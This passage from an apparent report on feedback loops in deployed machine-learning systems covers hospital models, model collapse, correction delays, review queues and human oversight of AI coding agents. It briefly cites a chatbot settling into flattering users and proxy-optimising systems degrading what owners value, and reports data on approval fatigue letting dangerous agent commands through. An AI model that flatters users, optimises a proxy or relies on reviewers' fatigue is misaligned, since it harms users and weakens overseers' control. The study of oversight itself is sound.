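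Akhil Vaid, a physician at Mount Sinai in New York, and colleagues simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They fixed each model's sensitivity at 90%, so that it caught nine in ten of the patients who would die or develop kidney injury. They then measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged. A model that predicted the risk of death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Lower specificity means more false alarms, which take up staff time.

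Using one model could also make another less accurate. When a hospital used a kidney-injury model first and then built a new model to predict deaths, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When it introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed. The records then show that patients with dangerous symptoms survived, but not that a model's warning contributed. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients the predictions affected, much as the lender should log its decisions.

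Retraining can improve hospital models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts at emergency triage whether a patient will need a hospital bed. Over six simulated years, a model that was never retrained scored 0.875 on a standard measure of how well it ranked patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Retraining every six months raised the score to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892. The unchanged model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that the pandemic caused the decline rather than the model's own influence. Retraining helps with changes of that kind, but it does harm when the model caused the change and the records don't show that it did.

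The direction of the effect depends on what clinicians do with a prediction. Fybish and Susnjak describe the reverse case, in which a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, so the prediction appears correct in the record.

### Models trained on generated text

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and earlier models wrote a growing share of it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. The models first lose rare material and may later produce output that barely resembles the original data.

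The main cause is sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of the original text, and a model generates 10,000 words for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that the word will not appear. If it doesn't, a successor that learns only from that text cannot recover it. Models can also add errors because they are too simple or because training is imperfect. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

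Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, the model deteriorated only slightly.

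Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers keep their old data and add generated data to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output. The amount of data alone does not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large dataset of only generated text still deteriorated, though more slowly.

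For a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could compare the two methods exactly. Call the error of the first model *E*. If each round replaces the data, the error after *n* rounds is *nE*. If the data accumulate, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*. By round *n*, the newest data make up only 1/*n* of the total, so the noise they add to the squared error shrinks with *n*². After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times *E* with replacement and about 1.63 times *E* with accumulation.

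Image models were a partial exception. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

Part of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment by another team, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. That team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Both descriptions are accurate, since the loop settled at a higher error than it started with.

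By 2026, researchers broadly agree on the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. Hardt reaches a similar result by treating real data as the true signal. If each new training set is 90% output from the latest model and 10% fresh real text, every round removes a tenth of the gap between the model and the real text. If developers also keep all the old output, the gap still closes, but halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the loop has already run. But Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling errors that erase rare words.

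Researchers still disagree about how much a stable loop loses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating generated data can leave a worse model than training on real data alone, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a significant loss of that kind as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse easy to avoid but take the loss of rare data seriously. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that generated training data could strengthen what a language model already did well while weakening skills it had barely acquired. Another paper titled *Position* (2026) argues that speakers of languages with little written text are especially exposed, because generated text can more easily swamp the small amount of real data. A developer who tracks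 only the average error could miss these losses, so the test set needs enough rare cases to score them separately.

### What a loop can settle on

The theory applies to fewer systems than its general language suggests. Hardt's derivation allows for a model that changes how often each kind of case appears, but holds only if every kind remains in the data. The lender that refuses every taxi driver violates this condition, so its loop can look settled and still be wrong about them. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, which fails when customers learn or a rival changes its model. Both analyses describe where retraining ends up, but not how much harm it does on the way or whether people would correct it in time.

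The most important omission is the choice of what to measure. Hardt's true signal is only the part of the *measured* outcome that does not depend on the model. If a platform measures watch time, that part may equally be a video's quality or how hard the video is to stop watching, and retraining will settle on either just as reliably.

Finding the model with the smallest possible error, instead of a stable one, does not solve this. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose odds depend on the prediction. Suppose it lands heads with a probability of 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its error is smaller because it makes the coin less random, which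 more than offsets the inaccuracy. Similarly, a platform could reduce its error by making its users more predictable.

A growth factor below 1 therefore does not show that a system is serving its purpose. A chatbot trained on users' approval could settle into flattering them, as one of OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT did, and retraining it on the same approval would preserve the flattery. To detect such problems, the operator needs a measure that the loop does not optimise. A video service, for example, could ask a random sample of viewers a week later whether they were glad they had watched.

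## Measuring whether correction arrives in time

How far a deviation grows before someone reverses it depends on the growth factor, the loop period and the correction time.

### The four parts of correction time

Suppose a video platform retrains its recommendation model every day. On 1 March, a fault makes the model show one category of videos 1% more often than it should. The extra views lead each new model to show the category even more, so the excess grows by 5% a day. On 16 March, the excess passes 2% and sets off an alarm. Engineers find the cause on 22 March, a manager approves a repair on 27 March, and on 31 March the category is back to its proper share. Correction takes 30 days: 15 for detection, 6 for diagnosis, 5 for decision and 4 for action.

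Cloud engineers already record similar times. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious failures of Microsoft's AI services and measured the time from onset to detection, from detection to diagnosis, and from onset to repair. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a further stage, triage, in which engineers judge a fault's severity and assign it to a team. Neither scheme times the decision separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats deciding as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. Operators should time that step separately too, because better monitoring tools will not shorten a wait for a manager's approval.

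*Detection* is the hardest part to measure because usually nobody sees the deviation start. Engineers can reconstruct the start by running every stored version of the model on the same fixed cases and finding the first that deviates. Part of the delay comes from the alarm's threshold. If the excess grows 5% a day, it takes 15 days to pass 2% but only 9 to pass 1.5%. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 11% of the incidents that monitors reported in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, against 3.8% in its other cloud services. The monitors also missed many incidents. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% elsewhere, and it was often users who noticed bad output. The log should therefore record who or what found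 each fault.

*Diagnosis* runs from the alarm until someone identifies a cause specific enough to act on. Support tickets usually show both times and any hand-offs between teams. Chen and colleagues found that engineers reassigned 14.3% of incidents reported by people, but about 9% of those reported by monitors. Engineers also resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, although familiar faults may be both easier to fix and more likely to have a guide.

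*Decision* lasts from the diagnosis to the approval of a remedy, including any time in a review queue. *Action* lasts from the approval until the measured quantity returns to normal, which may be well after the repair goes live. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the delay between deciding on a change and carrying it out can be technical, such as testing, or organisational, such as further approvals.

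The stages can also overlap or change order. If the platform's engineers had rolled back to February's model on 16 March and looked for the cause afterwards, diagnosis would have added nothing to the correction time.

Logs cover only faults that someone found. In a drill, an engineer plants a fault in a copy of the system without warning the people on duty, then times each stage. The engineer knows exactly when the fault began, so a drill gives a better measure of detection than most real incidents. But people plant the kinds of fault they can imagine, and monitors probably catch those sooner than other kinds.

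### How far a deviation grows in the meantime

If *g* is the growth factor and *n* is the correction time divided by the loop period, an uncorrected deviation ends up

*g*<sup>n</sup>

times as large as it began. With daily retraining and a 30-day correction time, *n* is 30. At 5% growth per cycle, the deviation is multiplied by 1.05<sup>30</sup>, or about 4.3, so the platform's 1% excess becomes 4.3%. With weekly retraining, only four full cycles fit into 30 days, and the multiplier is 1.05<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.2.

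This comparison assumes that the deviation grows by the same factor per cycle on both schedules, which may not hold. A weekly model takes in seven days of distorted data at once, so the deviation might grow as much in one weekly cycle as in seven daily ones. The weekly growth factor would then be 1.05<sup>7</sup>, or 1.41, and four cycles would multiply the deviation by 3.9. In that case, retraining less often would hardly help. An operator who moves to a slower schedule would need to measure the growth factor again.

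A deviation that grows 5% per daily cycle doubles in about 14 days. Cutting 14 days from the correction time therefore halves the final deviation, whichever stage they come from. If harm is proportional to the deviation, half of the harm over the 30 days occurs in the last ten.

### Correcting from old figures

The first calculation assumes a single correction at the end. Many teams instead correct continuously, adjusting the system in every cycle in proportion to the deviation they see. If their corrections act *m* cycles late, the deviation *x* follows

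*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *m*),

where *k* is the strength of the correction. Kuruklis (1994), in *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − ax<sub>n</sub> + bx<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*, worked out exactly when such a deviation dies away. One of the conditions is that

*g* < 1 + 1/*m*.

If growth is faster than that, no choice of *k* will work. Niamsup and Lenbury (2008), in *The Asymptotic Stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − a²x<sub>n−1</sub> + bx<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*, later found a mistaken step in the proof but confirmed the conclusion.

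The limit is fairly easy to derive. Look for a deviation that changes by a constant factor λ in each cycle. Substituting *x*(*t*) = λ<sup>t</sup> into the equation gives

λ<sup>m</sup>(*g* − λ) = *k*.

The left-hand side, plotted against λ, is a hump that is zero at λ = 0 and λ = *g* and peaks at λ = *gm*/(*m* + 1). With no correction, λ equals *g*. As the correction gets stronger, λ falls towards the peak but no further. Once *k* is greater than the height of the hump, no positive λ solves the equation, and the deviation swings from one side to the other. Steady growth can turn into steady decline before the swings start only if the peak lies below λ = 1, which requires *g* to be below 1 + 1/*m*. The same limit applies when the deviation swings, because by the Gauss–Lucas theorem, a standard result about polynomials, every solution can die away only if the peak lies below λ = 1.

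For *m* = 30, the limit is about 1.033, so a correction of this kind cannot stabilise a loop that grows by 5% per cycle. At best it reduces the growth factor to 1.05 × 30/31, or growth of about 1.6% per cycle, and the deviation doubles in 43 days instead of 14. To stabilise a loop growing at 5%, the correction would have to act fewer than 20 cycles late. With weekly retraining and the same growth per cycle, a 30-day delay is at most five cycles and the limit is at least 1.2, so the correction could stabilise the loop.

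Because (1 + 1/*m*)<sup>m</sup> is always below 2.72, no late proportional correction can control a deviation that would grow more than 2.72-fold during the delay. The platform's multiplier of 4.3 is well above that limit.

Even below the limit, the correction must be the right strength. For 2% growth and a delay of 30 cycles, Kuruklis's formula requires *k* to be between 0.020 and 0.040. A weaker correction cannot keep up with the growth, and a stronger one produces widening swings.

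The swings occur even in a loop with no growth of its own. Suppose a deviation has stood at 1 for a month, and a team starts to correct it with *k* = 0.1, using figures that are 30 days old. The deviation falls by 0.1 a day and reaches zero on day 10. But the figures still show a deviation of 1, so the team goes on subtracting. By day 40, when the figures finally reach zero, the deviation is −2.55. The team then overcorrects in the other direction. When *g* = 1, the correction has to satisfy

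0 < *k* < 2 cos(*m*π / (2*m* + 1)),

according to Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − x<sub>n</sub> + Ax<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*. For *m* = 30, the upper limit is about 0.05, half of what the team used. The players in Sterman's beer game made much the same mistake.

This limit does not apply to a full stop, because people can freeze the model without knowing the size of the deviation. Freezing it on day 30 would stop the deviation from growing, but the 4.3% excess would remain until someone repaired the model or rolled it back.

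The team could also correct the deviation it *expects* today, estimated by multiplying the month-old figure by 4.3 and then allowing for every correction made since. With a perfect forecast, the delay would no longer limit which loops the team could control. But forecasts this far ahead are sensitive to error. If growth is really 6%, the deviation has grown 5.7-fold, and the forecast is a quarter too low. Any measurement error in the old figure is also multiplied by 4.3.

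### When faster retraining backfires

Faster correction improves both calculations, but faster retraining can leave an institution worse off even when each update is sensible at the time.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and loan applicants who keep adapting to each other. Good applicants, who would repay, can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their application. Bad applicants can fake their details cheaply or pay more to become creditworthy. Moderate lenders accept the fakers, while strict lenders reject them but also turn away good applicants who have not strengthened their applications. Within each group, strategies that earn more than average become more common.

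To test the effect of speed, Couto and colleagues assumed that 85% of applicants were good, and that a lender gained 20 from a good loan and lost 50 on a bad one. The model could then settle into a strict outcome, where all lenders are strict, good applicants pay the extra cost and fakers get no loans, or a moderate outcome, where all lenders are moderate and fakers get loans. Lenders earn an average of 17 per applicant in the strict outcome and 9.5 in the moderate one. The share of starting points that led to the moderate outcome was 30% when lenders adapted at the same speed as applicants, and 52% when they adapted five times as fast.

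The model's equations suggest why. If all the bad applicants are faking, being moderate is more profitable for lenders as long as fewer than 56% of good applicants have strengthened their applications. Good applicants have a reason to do so while more than 10% of lenders are strict. If lenders move fast, almost all of them can turn moderate before enough applicants have responded, and good applicants then no longer have a reason to strengthen their applications. Each lender follows the profits available at the time, but together they end up with the outcome they like least. Good applicants are better off because they get loans without the extra cost.

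This is a theoretical result with two options per group and no data from real lenders. In 2021, Zrnic and colleagues found that faster updates by a decision-maker lowered the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues note this finding and think the difference may arise because their own model has many competing institutions instead of one. An operator cannot assume either result. Where people have a reason to game the system, it is worth trying two retraining schedules on separate groups and comparing the losses.

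### Replacing a proxy before it does harm

Sometimes the objective itself needs correcting. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose proxy objective covers only some of the things its owner values, all of which compete for limited resources. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually leaves the owner worse off than at the start. The main conditions are that each additional amount of a valued thing adds less benefit, and that the neglected things can fall far enough to do serious harm.

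One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and quality. As the system raises those two equally and reduces diversity and well-being, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5. The total then falls to about 14 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero, while the proxy keeps rising. If the system moves at a steady speed and takes six days to reach the peak, the total is back to 16 by day 12.

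Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the owner inspect the system at regular intervals and either stop it, keep the proxy or replace it. This doesn't help against a system that would destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the owner's safest choice is to switch such a system off at once. But suppose the system sacrifices neglected things only as far as its gains require. The owner can then choose a proxy made up of whatever matters most at the moment, and for small movements from the current state, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Improvement is guaranteed if

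speed of the system × time between inspections

is less than the distance over which this remains true. In the example, the owner would need a new proxy by day six, and a monthly review would come too late.

In the proof, the owner sees the system's whole state, knows what matters most and changes the proxy instantly. A real operator should add the time needed to notice that a change is needed and make it to the interval between reviews. The system must also let the owner change its proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper containing this proof with other work on limiting how strongly a system optimises. Such limits are the alternative when an owner cannot inspect the system more often.

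### A one-page measurement sheet

The sheet below uses the video platform's figures, with invented results for past harms and drills. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, recommends measuring the effects that remain after engineers restore a system. The last row follows that recommendation.

| Entry | How to obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
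| Loop period | Deployment log | 1 day |
| Growth factor, with range | Successive models scored on fixed cases | 1.05 (1.03 to 1.07) |
| Detection time | Stored model versions, alarm log, drills | 15 days |
| Diagnosis time | Tickets, including hand-offs | 6 days |
| Decision time | Approval records, including queues | 5 days |
| Action time | Deployment log, and date of return to normal | 4 days |
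| Growth before correction | *g*<sup>n</sup> | 4.3-fold (2.4 to 7.6) |
| Limit for late proportional correction | 1 + 1/*m* | 1.033 |
| How people found past harms | Incident reports | 6 by monitors, 4 by users, 2 by chance |
| Planted faults found in drills | Drill records | 6 of 10 |
| Effects left after repair | Check of data, customers and other systems | Distorted views still in the training data |

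The ranges matter as much as the central figures. At 3% growth, the platform's late correction could be just enough to contain the loop, but at 7% it would fail. An operator who can't narrow that range should plan for the upper end.

Averages of past correction times are especially unreliable. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič simulated incidents and concluded that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends. A few very long incidents dominate the mean, and jabenninghoff, in *measuring incidents*, recommends looking at the median and the worst cases instead. Even these measures are unreliable when there are few incidents. Suppose a firm has 20 incidents a year, and about two thirds of them last between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical duration. If the firm becomes 10% faster at correcting them, random variation will make the next year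 look slower more than a third of the time, even if it uses a geometric mean to limit the influence of the longest incidents. The firm would do better to set out the stages of each serious incident.

Some incidents should not be averaged together. In 75 of the 156 failures that Ranganathan and colleagues examined, engineers took no action beyond monitoring, so the durations of those failures are weak evidence of how fast the firm can repair a growing fault. Timing can also stop before the underlying fault is fixed. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the generative AI incidents but that only 7.6% of the fixes changed code, because engineers under pressure first use whatever restores the service. If the platform reset the category's share but left the distorted views in its training data, the excess could start growing again after the incident was closed. Targets make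 such errors more likely. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that simple measures of rare events create perverse incentives, and a team with a target for correction time has a reason to record a fault as starting later than it did.

The sheet also leaves out harms that nobody has found. If real harms are as hard to detect as the planted ones, the platform's 12 recorded harms suggest that about eight more went undetected. Those still running are likely to be the slowest to detect, so the recorded detection times are, on average, too short.

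When someone finds a harm by chance, the operator should enter as the detection time the longest possible wait for a check that would reliably have caught it. Suppose an engineer noticed a harm after 20 days while looking at a chart for another purpose. Entering 20 days would treat luck as a safeguard. If the reliable check is a quarterly audit, the wait could be 90 days. At 5% a day, the deviation would grow about 80-fold in 90 days, compared with 2.7-fold in 20, unless something else slowed it first.

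## Checking whether reviewers can keep up

Correction usually has to wait for a person. At the video platform, finding the cause and approving the repair took 11 of the 30 days. *Review capacity* is the number of cases or changes that reviewers can properly examine in a given time. Operators can easily overestimate it, because delays stay short until a team is nearly at capacity and then grow steeply. Delays can also stay short because reviewers have stopped paying attention.

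### How queues grow

Suppose a reviewer takes six minutes over an average case and so handles 10 an hour. In the standard single-server model, cases arrive at random moments and review times vary widely around their average. If a new case finds an average of *L* others on hand, including the one under review, it takes (*L* + 1) × 6 minutes on average to get through. *L* itself equals the number of arrivals per hour multiplied by the hours each case stays. Combining the two gives

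average time in hours = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate).

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average cases on hand | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

The delay depends on spare capacity. When arrivals rise from 9 to 9.9 an hour, spare capacity falls from 1 case an hour to 0.1, so a 10% rise in work makes the delay ten times as long. Making review times more regular helps, but not enough. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at 9.9 arrivals an hour would still be about five hours. The average is also about five hours when two reviewers share a queue that receives 19.8 cases an hour.

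The delay also builds slowly. A reviewer who starts with an empty queue and receives 9.9 cases an hour will have only about 20 waiting after a 40-hour week, so the first few weeks look much better than the long run. If more than 10 cases arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing and has no long-run average. A runaway loop can push arrivals above that rate if its errors generate alerts or complaints. If arrivals start at 9 an hour and grow by 5% a day, they exceed 10 within three days.

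### Deciding which cases people should see

Most operators send only some cases to people. *Operating Imperfect AI*, a mathematical study by Ziyao Wang and Svetlozar Rachev, works out which ones. A model gives each case a risk score, and the operator either accepts the automated decision or puts the case in a queue for review. The cheapest policy sends a case to a reviewer when

expected cost of an automated error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the added delay.

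The last term is the delay that one more case causes for the others, and it grows with the backlog. The minimum score for review should therefore rise as the queue lengthens. A slightly doubtful loan application may be worth reviewing when the reviewers are idle, but not when 100 cases are waiting.

If the model degrades, the same score means a greater chance of error, which is a reason to lower the threshold for sending cases to human reviewers. But a degraded model also fills the reviewers' queue, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold should fall as long as the harm from errors increases more than the harm from delay. They expect this to hold in fields such as fraud detection and health care, where missing a case does far more harm than reviewing it late.

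In a simulation of a content moderation team with five reviewers, a policy that responded to both the backlog and the model's condition had a 55% lower total cost than a fixed threshold. That comparison overstates the policy's benefit, because the fixed threshold left an average of 0.22 cases in the system, so the reviewers had almost nothing to do. A comparison with a policy that responded only to the backlog is more informative. Responding to the model's condition as well lowered the total cost only from 27.0 to 26.1, but it cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

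There is also a workload beyond which no policy works. Suppose a firm handles 100 cases an hour, and its own safety standard requires people to see the riskiest 8 when the model works well and the riskiest 25 when it has degraded. If the model is degraded 20% of the time, the required reviews average

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 25 = 11.4 an hour.

One reviewer who handles 10 decisions an hour cannot keep up. Either the queue grows without limit, or the firm automates decisions it has classed as too risky to automate. A second reviewer would solve the problem. Faster repairs might also solve it, because if the model is degraded only 10% of the time, the average falls to 9.7 decisions an hour, which one reviewer can just sustain, though with long delays.

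An operator who raises the threshold for review under pressure keeps the queue short by leaving more errors unexamined. The operator should therefore set a maximum threshold in advance and record the current threshold alongside the queue length. Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### A company that doubled its output of code

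*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of an overloaded review process. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes per engineer accepted into the company's software each month.

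The company approached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The company closed the gap mainly with automated review.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
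| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of changes tripled, and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. The share that people commented on nearly halved, but they still commented on more changes than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the drop in recorded scrutiny doesn't necessarily mean they took less care.

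Close review also slowed down. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all changes, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell, largely because more changes bypassed close review. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that close review had recovered.

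The data on faults are a reason for less concern. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something went wrong, fell slightly as a share of all changes and did not rise among developers after they adopted AI. Within a week of an AI-written change, developers made a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also added a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work.

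This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence about slow damage, because reverts miss many defects, including any that nobody notices, and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. This company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

The overload extends beyond this company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational firm in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said they more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Developers also reported seeing more authors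 who could not explain their own changes.

Missing context in the description of a change had become less common according to 47% of developers and more common according to 20%, and developers also reported that repeated mistakes had become less common. These are the impressions of the 9% of invited developers who responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

The backlog can be much larger when AI finds faults and people must repair them. Suppose an AI system reports 5,000 software flaws at once to a team that can repair 50 a week. The team would need 100 weeks to repair them all, even if no more reports arrived.

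### Why attention fails first

The queue formula assumes that a reviewer keeps spending six minutes on each case. But reviewers can keep up with almost any number of cases by spending less time on each, so they may stop checking cases properly long before a queue appears.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the reason in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness of events they need to take over from it. They are then least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that the firm kept them on to handle.

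Reviewers can go days without seeing an error. Suppose one case in 100 contains an error, and an automated filter removes 89% of the errors before a person looks. About one in 900 of the remaining cases then contains an error. A person who reviews 80 cases a day would see one about every 11 working days, and would be right to approve almost every case in between.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe several ways people respond to review work. In *automation bias*, they accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. In *approval fatigue*, people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Reviewers also take shortcuts. Experienced developers overseeing AI coding agents have treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and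 assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The paper argues a position without new measurements, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

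Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the absolute rate may understate the rate among ordinary users. These limitations don't explain the decline within sessions as easily, and approval fatigue would produce such a decline.

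People may learn to direct their attention better. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agents more often. This suggests that they have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. The finding does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

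How closely people review also seems to depend on the kind of decision. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently do read plans. An operator can therefore let machines handle routine permissions and ask people fewer, more substantial questions. Mitchell and her co-authors similarly recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all the related changes together. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. However, initial evidence suggests that people dislike tools designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

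### Why unchecked use can spread

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the market pushes firms to use output they cannot check instead of using less of it. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of checking the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long errors take to show. What machines can do therefore outgrows what people can afford to check, and using unchecked output can become profitable for each firm even when it is harmful overall.

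Suppose a firm sells AI-written engineering reports. Checking a report costs $40 and catches every serious error. One report in 50 has such an error, which causes $5,000 of damage. The firm pays $1,000 of that and other people bear the rest. Skipping the check therefore costs the firm an average of $20 a report, which is less than the $40 check, so the firm doesn't check. But the total damage averages $100 a report, so the check would have been worth its cost to everyone combined.

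While a report costs $90 to produce, the firm has no business, because even unchecked reports would lose money. Unchecked reports become profitable when the cost falls below $80. Checked reports become profitable only below $60, and even then they earn $20 less than unchecked ones. Cheaper automation has therefore created a trade in unchecked reports, even though no one has become more reckless.

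Checking is getting cheaper for some work, contrary to the argument's assumption that it stays expensive. JD.com's analysts went from about 15 minutes a case to 3 when a model gathered the evidence, although some of the saving may reflect hastier approvals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which automated systems searched real open-source software for flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Catalini and colleagues themselves note that the first widely used AI products were ones whose output people could check in seconds. Checking is most likely to stay expensive where errors take months to appear or where people disagree about what counts as an error.

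It also assumes that firms escape much of the damage. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $5,000, it would check every report. The company that He and colleagues studied presumably bears much of the damage from its own broken software, yet it still let the share of changes with human review fall. Since the revert rate stayed flat, reviewing less may have been sensible rather than a way of pushing harm onto others. A lender that wrongly refuses good applicants fits the argument better, because the applicants bear most of the harm and the error never shows up as a default.

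Catalini and colleagues add that review capacity may shrink over time. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of people who can later check it. Experienced staff meanwhile turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. The survey by Newman and colleagues gives some support for this, as 62% of respondents said reviews felt less like a chance to mentor authors and 19% disagreed. But respondents were almost evenly split on whether reviews had become less useful for understanding the codebase. These answers describe how the work feels, and it will take years to see whether firms run short of experts.

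### Machine reviewers and shared blind spots

Machines can also do the checking, and they do not tire. The benefit of adding a machine reviewer depends on which errors it misses as well as how many. Suppose people miss 10% of errors and the machine also misses 10%. If its misses are independent of theirs, only 1% of errors get past both. But if the machine misses half of the errors that people miss, 5% get past both.

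The same applies when one AI system writes something and another checks it. Ghanem, drawing on a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software written by people, expresses the chance that a flaw gets through as

average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance.

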